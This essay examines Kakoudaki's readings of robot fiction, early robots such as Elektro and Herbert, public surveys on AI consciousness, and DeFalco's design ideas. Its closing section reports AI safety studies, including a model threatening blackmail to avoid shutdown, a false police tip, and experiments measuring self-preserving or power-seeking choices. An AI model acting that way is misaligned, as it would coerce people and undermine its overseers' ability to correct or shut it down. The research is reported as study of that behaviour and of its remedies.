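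Kakoudaki points out that there would be no test if Nathan had given Ava skin, hair and clothes, because only her visible machinery shows the difference between her and a woman. So Ava has to act the part of a machine. She also plays several female stereotypes, such as the innocent girl who needs a man's guidance and the maiden locked in a tower, and Caleb falls for her. He is not a secure judge, since at one point he doubts his own humanity and cuts himself to check. Heffernan, whom Kakoudaki quotes, sees Caleb as a dehumanised tech worker whose employer has mined him for data.

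Nathan's servant Kyoko cooks, serves at table, dances and sleeps with him. She never speaks, and Nathan tells Caleb that talking to her is a waste of time. She is an android, but Caleb and viewers take her for a woman, even though they know by then that Nathan builds sophisticated androids. Kakoudaki attributes this mistake to the stereotype of the silent, sexually available Asian servant, which is so familiar that nobody wonders much about Kyoko's silence. Kyoko would fail Turing's test because she has no language, but she passes a more practical test by living among people without arousing suspicion.

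Then Kyoko peels back her skin and shows the metal underneath. Viewers have to withdraw the status they had given her, which Kakoudaki calls unmaking. When Kyoko and Ava attack Nathan, he smashes half of Kyoko's face, which makes it easier to see her as a thing. Ava instead makes herself look more human. After Nathan dies, she takes skin and limbs from the discarded android women in his closet, most of the skin from an Asian one, and dresses as a fashionable white woman. She leaves without helping any of the others, and Caleb stays locked in the house.

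Stereotype probably explains less here than Kakoudaki thinks. Kyoko looks human, and in ordinary life anything that looks that human is human, so Caleb would at first take her for human even without prejudice. Prejudice might be needed to explain why he doesn't reconsider when she says nothing for days.

Nathan's behaviour matters most to the argument. He bullies Kyoko and uses her for sex, and his treatment of her looks the same whether one takes her for a woman or a machine. Kakoudaki infers that it doesn't depend on what Kyoko is, and concludes that a fixation on how people might treat artificial beings can hide "the social problem of how we treat people".

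Nathan built Kyoko and never believed she was a woman, so his conduct toward her can't show how he would treat one, though it may make viewers suspect the worst. Caleb is a better example. He is embarrassed because he thinks he is watching a rich man bully a servant, but he goes back to working out whether Ava has feelings.

### From the film to real AI

A screenwriter can decide that an android has an inner life, and a director can show the audience signs of it, as when Ava smiles to herself late in *Ex Machina* with nobody left to deceive. A real AI system either has experiences or doesn't, and no writer, court or parliament can change that by deciding otherwise. If it has none, people who deny it rights are not repeating what Victor did.

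This is a serious objection to reading the article as a guide to AI, but it doesn't refute Kakoudaki's claim about recognition. People will grant or withhold recognition long before anyone knows the facts, and Kyoko's case suggests they will judge by role and appearance.

There is some evidence that the public draws conclusions about a machine's mind from the job it does, and that people who know more about how AI works are less inclined to. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to match human performance as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list for which a majority of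 the researchers thought so.

The way an AI behaves also affects whether people see it as conscious. Agnew reports for the Collective Intelligence Project that 58.3% of 1,024 people surveyed found spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity a somewhat or very convincing sign of consciousness in an AI, and 49.5% said the same of an AI discussing its own goals or motives. Some participants mentioned that a chatbot had slowly changed its tone. Companies can train a model to show or avoid any of these behaviors.

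Bodies matter less than the film suggests. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Chatbots came first for 29%, and robots and science fiction for only 8%. Unlike Kyoko, a chatbot has language but no body, so the stereotypes that helped her pass as human may have little to do with how people judge Claude or ChatGPT. Even so, a chatbot that acts as a patient therapist also plays a role that people recognise.

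Some philosophers would say that judging by performance is the right method. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", the view that if a robot performs equivalently to a being with moral status, it should get comparable status. Kyoko would then have qualified before anyone saw the metal, so seeing it should have changed nothing. Danaher's view fits Kakoudaki's reading of the film well, but it is much more demanding, because he makes a claim about what people owe to a machine, while she explains how people came to accept one.

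Researchers have also begun to look for evidence that doesn't depend on a performance. *The state of AI consciousness research* describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic, inserted a concept into a model's internal activity. The model reported an intrusive thought before it had written anything about the concept. This suggests that some models can detect something about their own internal states, but it doesn't show that they feel anything, just as examining the machinery inside Kyoko wouldn't have shown that she did.

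### Two responses to uncertainty

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, thinks the appearance of consciousness is the immediate danger. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warns of "seemingly conscious AI", which would imitate consciousness well enough to convince people. He fears that they would then campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. In *The conscious AI is coming* (The Japan Times, 2025), he calls debates about whether AI can truly be conscious "a distraction". He wants companies to build AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog) and never claims to suffer or to want to live independently.

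The opposing view is that the possibility of real consciousness deserves attention now. *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* introduces a public guide for people whose chatbots seem conscious to them. The guide says, as Suleyman does, that people readily project feelings onto AI. It says today's systems are probably not conscious, but that nobody can be certain and future systems could be. The post cites a survey of experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance that conscious AI could exist by mid-century. In a paper cited in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long go further, arguing that by 2030 people should acknowledge a duty to give AI systems moral consideration because the probability of consciousness will not be negligible.

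Suleyman, these advocates of AI welfare and the survey researchers do not draw on Kakoudaki, but her article is still useful for thinking about Suleyman's proposal. Nathan follows half of it with Ava, whose machinery is always visible, and Caleb falls for her anyway. Kyoko comes closer to the other half because she cannot speak, and so cannot say that she suffers. If a real machine had experiences, training it never to mention them would make it easier to mistreat and would remove one possible source of evidence of them.

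That evidence is poor, though. Ethan Perez and colleagues, whose work *The state of AI consciousness research* also covers, found that language models strongly endorsed the statement "I am phenomenally conscious". The tendency was stronger in models trained further on human feedback. A model's claim to be conscious, or its denial, may therefore reflect its training more than whether it is conscious. Suleyman is right that such claims can mislead people. But stopping a model from making them doesn't settle whether it has experiences, so it is odd to call that question a distraction.

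### What the public believes

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a November and December 2024 survey of 1,099 US adults, a sample meant to represent the country. Asked whether sentient robots or AIs already exist, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. The researchers put the same question to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for studies, and only 11% said yes. Yet 64% of the Prolific group had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample, so belief in sentient AI doesn't simply come from talking to chatbots.

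Survey answers about machine consciousness depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* asked 1,736 people in Poland to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to it. A scale lets people register a slight suspicion that a yes-or-no question would make them round up or down, so this result does not mean that three-quarters of Poles think of ChatGPT as a person.

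Suspecting that an AI has experiences also doesn't lead directly to moral concern. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had experiences before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among AI researchers. The public's median estimate of the probability that AI would have experiences was 5% for 2024 and 30% for 2034. Sebo and Long want people to act on a much smaller chance than most people say they would need.

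In Pauketat and colleagues' national sample of Americans, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Such a ban raises a question close to the popular one about *Frankenstein*, whether Victor should have made the creature at all. Kakoudaki reasonably finds that question evasive in the novel because the creature is already alive and asking for help. The question is better suited to sentient AI if nobody has built one yet.

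## Elektro, ASIMO and care robots: what fiction does to engineering

Engineers have been building machines that look like fictional robots for almost a century, though they may not have built one that feels anything. These machines fit easily into a tidy history in which writers imagine a machine and engineers gradually catch up. Čapek introduced the robot in *R.U.R.*, and in 1939 Westinghouse showed Elektro, a walking, talking robot, at the New York World's Fair. Asimov wrote stories in which robots obey laws, and in 2000 Honda introduced ASIMO, a humanoid that walks on two legs.

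Kakoudaki lays out this history in order to reject it. Čapek was protesting against the mechanisation of labour, while Westinghouse was advertising its products, so a history that runs from one to the other makes the advertising look like the fulfilment of the protest. Elektro was also a poor example of progress because its technology was already dated in 1939.

### Inside Elektro

Elektro stood 2.1 metres tall, weighed 118 kilograms and performed 26 tricks, including counting and smoking a cigarette. It replied to its operators with gramophone records. As Marsh explains in *Elektro the Moto-Man Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair*, it didn't understand what they said. An operator spoke into a microphone in groups of three, one and two syllables. A circuit turned the syllables into electrical pulses, which opened a shutter in front of a lamp. A light-sensitive tube offstage picked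 up the flash and started the motors through telephone relays. "Tell us how old you are" and "Count your age with fingers" could start the same trick because they have the same rhythm.

Elektro only seemed to walk, and crowds loved it. It bent its left knee, dragged its right leg behind and rolled along a track on wheels. In *What Can Fiction about Artificial Persons Tell Us about the Human Brain?* (2024), an episode of American University's neuroscience podcast *Lobes and Robes*, Kakoudaki talked about the fascination of an uncanny presence, "like a little metal combination of materials that seems to walk".

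Elektro descended from a practical device that only later took a human appearance from fiction. In the 1920s Westinghouse wanted to operate electrical substations by telephone, and its engineer Roy Wensley designed Televox, a set of control units that threw switches in response to coded tones. When the advertising department refused to help with publicity, Wensley cut a crude human figure out of wallboard, put the control unit in its body and called it Herbert. In February 1928 Herbert unveiled a portrait of George Washington at a New York club. Reporters soon claimed that it could run an entire home, and Wensley worked hard to correct them.

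Marsh still thinks it would be wrong to dismiss Elektro as a publicity stunt, since its builders were trying to turn science fiction into reality by making a voice-activated robot. Giving Televox a head and legs also had practical effects, because it brought the device to people's attention. After Herbert's debut, the US military looked into using Televox to fire guns remotely, and rural airports considered using it to switch on runway lights, though neither use needed the head or legs.

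Marsh also mentions Rastus, the black robot that Abnet connects with Westinghouse's message of robotic slavery, but only as one of several models the engineers built. An accurate history of the relays can therefore leave out the message the company was promoting. Someone who knew only the cultural history, though, might think Westinghouse had set out to build a mechanical man, when its aim was to control substations.

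### Both real and imaginary

Kakoudaki argued for combining the two kinds of knowledge in *Studying Robots, between Science and the Humanities* (2007), some years before her book. She wrote that scientists treat the robot as a promise that motivates research, while humanities scholars treat it as a fictional figure through which people express feelings about technology, difference and justice. She proposed a method that would draw on both views and drop the opposition between fantasy and reality. She wrote that robots, as cultural figures, are both real and imaginary, and that "it is often their imaginary qualities that fuel and inspire actual research".

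She later gave a talk on the same subject, *Are Robots Real?*, at the University of Maryland. Its abstract repeats most of the article's, but ends by saying that, whatever roboticists claim about real robots being on the way, the cultural power of robots comes from "their unreality, their virtuality". This unreality thesis is a little hard to reconcile with the statement that robots are both real and imaginary.

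The two claims are compatible, because the thesis explains why robots attract people and the other claim describes what some of those people go on to do. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, quoted in DeFalco's *Reading Robots* (2025), walked out of *Star Wars* in 1977 "transformed" and dates his love of robots from that day. An imaginary robot gave him a reason to work on real ones, whether or not he believed that anyone was about to manufacture C-3PO.

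This doesn't support the simple history in which fiction led to real robots. A film can make someone want to be an engineer without contributing anything to the engineering, and Čapek's writing didn't help anyone make a machine balance on two legs.

But real robots also influence fictional ones, which is harder to reconcile with the unreality thesis. The design of the robot in the film *Robot and Frank* (2012) comes from ASIMO. If machines like ASIMO become common, some of the cultural power of fictional robots will presumably come from people's experience of actual robots. This is compatible with the 2007 article, which describes the scientific and humanistic approaches as fueling each other. It fits less easily with the last sentence of the Maryland abstract, which credits the fictional tradition alone.

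### Reading a robot as a text

Amelia DeFalco, a literary scholar who studies care robots, wants robot designers to work with people who study robot fiction, among whom she names Kakoudaki. She says fiction affects what engineers build. It also shapes what the public expects of a robot, and therefore how people behave when they meet one. Because fiction explores what a robot's look, voice and movements mean to people, she thinks anyone who wants to understand real robots should study them together with fictional ones.

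Public expectations cause trouble for engineers. DeFalco quotes the roboticist Alan Winfield, who wrote in *New Scientist* in 2011 that fiction is a blessing and a curse for his field. It provides inspiration, motivation and thought experiments, but it also leaves roboticists explaining why robotics "has failed to deliver when it hasn't", the same problem Wensley had with Herbert in 1928.

DeFalco uses the term "hermeneutic design" for design that includes this kind of interpretation. A team would ask what a robot's body and manner suggest, including associations the team didn't intend, and whether those associations repeat old hierarchies of race and gender. She combines this with the idea of an affordance, a term she learned from Conor McGinn, a robot engineer at Trinity College Dublin. An affordance is what an object makes possible for a particular user. A chair lets most people sit, but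 someone who can't bend at the hips may use it to hold books.

DeFalco makes little use of Kakoudaki's work. She names Kakoudaki as a possible collaborator, quotes only one line, about artificial people taking part in "ontological, political, and existential debates", and cites her in two notes. DeFalco doesn't use the unreality thesis, and her method doesn't need it, because she treats every robot, fictional or real, as a designed object that people can interpret.

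The method works quite well on ASIMO. Honda's robot is 130 centimetres tall and has a helmet-like head with a black visor, which it tilts up towards the person in front of it. DeFalco thinks it looks like a shy child or a cartoon astronaut. She draws on the critic Sianne Ngai's argument that people love cute things because they submit to us, and concludes that the design makes the robot look subservient. ASIMO could be called an adorable version of Kakoudaki's mechanical slave, though DeFalco doesn't apply the term to it. She also takes the name, which stands for Advanced Step in Innovative Mobility, as a reference to Asimov, which it may be, though the acronym alone doesn't prove it.

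A similar doubt applies to Sophia, the humanoid that Hanson Robotics launched in 2016. Sophia has a woman's face with realistic synthetic skin, and a clear casing at the back of the head shows the hardware. DeFalco draws "a direct line" between this design and Ava in *Ex Machina*, which came out the year before. The resemblance is striking and the dates allow for influence, but these alone can't establish where the idea came from, because a company might also choose a clear casing simply to show off its machinery.

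### Mothers, servants and companions

DeFalco's main example of a dangerous robot is Mother, in the Netflix film *I Am Mother* (2019). Mother is a hulking metal machine with a gentle female voice, who grows a human embryo in an artificial womb and raises the girl, Daughter, in a bunker. A wounded stranger arrives and accuses Mother of violence. Mother turns out to be one body of a networked AI that is meant to preserve the human species and has been doing so by killing the people it judges unfit.

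DeFalco reads the film as setting cold robotic calculation against a human morality that values individuals. She objects that both sides are fixed from the start. Daughter shows no sign of having been brought up by a machine, and years of raising a child do not change Mother. DeFalco groups the film with *The Terminator* and other robot apocalypses, and she is more interested in its assumptions about humanity than in whether such a machine could exist.

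Someone worried about AI risk would notice a different part of the plot. Mother has no malice and a goal that sounds admirable, but she carries it out in a way her designers presumably didn't want. DeFalco says the crisis comes from the robot "misinterpreting" its function, and she lists other films in which a robot pursues one aim regardless of suffering. She rightly treats this as a convention of the genre, but it also resembles the flawed objectives that the Center for AI Safety warns about. A reader trained to see only the convention could miss the resemblance.

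In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, argues that robots aren't people and that owners should treat them as "servants you own". DeFalco replies that nobody can use the word "slave" as a harmless metaphor after centuries of racial violence, and that a designer who makes a robot a slave also makes its user a master.

Bryson and DeFalco differ more in tone than in substance. Bryson worries about people who mistake robots for persons, and DeFalco doesn't claim that robots are persons. Bryson could drop the word "slave" and keep most of her argument, but DeFalco would still object to what commanding a humanlike servant does to the person giving the orders. Whether it has any effect is a question about human behaviour, and films can suggest an answer but can't establish one. In *Robot and Frank*, the robot persuades its elderly owner, a former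 burglar, to wipe its memory so that the police can't use it against him. Frank is distressed to hear that his helper isn't alive, so giving it orders doesn't seem to have hardened him.

Louisa Hall's novel *Speak* (2015) raises a more practical worry for designers. Children in the novel become so attached to robot companions called babybots that the adults ban the robots and take them away. The children then stutter, stiffen and lose sensation. DeFalco values the book because the relationship with the robot changes the child, which doesn't happen in *I Am Mother*. The lesson for a company making companion robots is to consider what will happen to users when it withdraws the product. Its designers might have thought of that without reading Hall, but the novel makes it difficult to ignore.

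DeFalco calls her essay speculative and presents no robot designed by her method. She also doubts that commercial pressures will leave much room for it. Her readings show what a designer could notice in a robot, but there is no evidence yet that noticing it leads to better robots.

### Robot stories as training data

Fiction can now affect a machine without first inspiring an engineer, because language models learn from text that includes robot stories. Kakoudaki could not have considered this in 2014.

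In Anthropic's blackmail tests, Claude Opus 4 threatened a fictional engineer in up to 96% of trials to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and didn't prepare it for tests in which it used software tools on its own. They think the model therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned from its original training text, "most likely" from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

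The researchers then trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none written to be about blackmail, and the models misbehaved less. Anthropic's public version of *Teaching Claude Why* reports that a large set of such stories, together with documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that stories can change a model, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

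To find the cause, researchers have to change a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch and gave each one thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it served goals such as self-preservation or power at the expense of the model's developers. They drew the scenarios from articles and textbooks, and wrote extra training documents to match only those from articles.

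| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary talk about AI seems to make a model behave worse. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as fictional characters such as HAL, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from fiction. Extra documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, and only on the scenarios they matched. After further training to make the models safe and helpful, the version trained on those documents throughout chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model.

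Tice and colleagues also tried fiction by itself, adding well-behaved AIs to public-domain novels, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They found that the novels helped much less than documents describing what an AI should do in a crisis, and suggest that too much of a novel is scenery and plot. Anthropic had more success with stories, perhaps because its stories narrated the character's reasoning, though it also used more capable models and different tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they are still unsure what makes a story work.

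The relevant stories may be about humans rather than robots. AI assistants "absorb traits from human characters they resemble", according to the subtitle of *Story Imprinting* (2026). Kakoudaki's reading of robot fiction makes the distinction between human and robot characters less clear. If fictional robots rebel because their authors modelled them on workers and slaves, a language model that learns to resist shutdown from those robots is learning it indirectly from stories about people. That inference goes beyond what Kakoudaki has argued and what these experiments tested.
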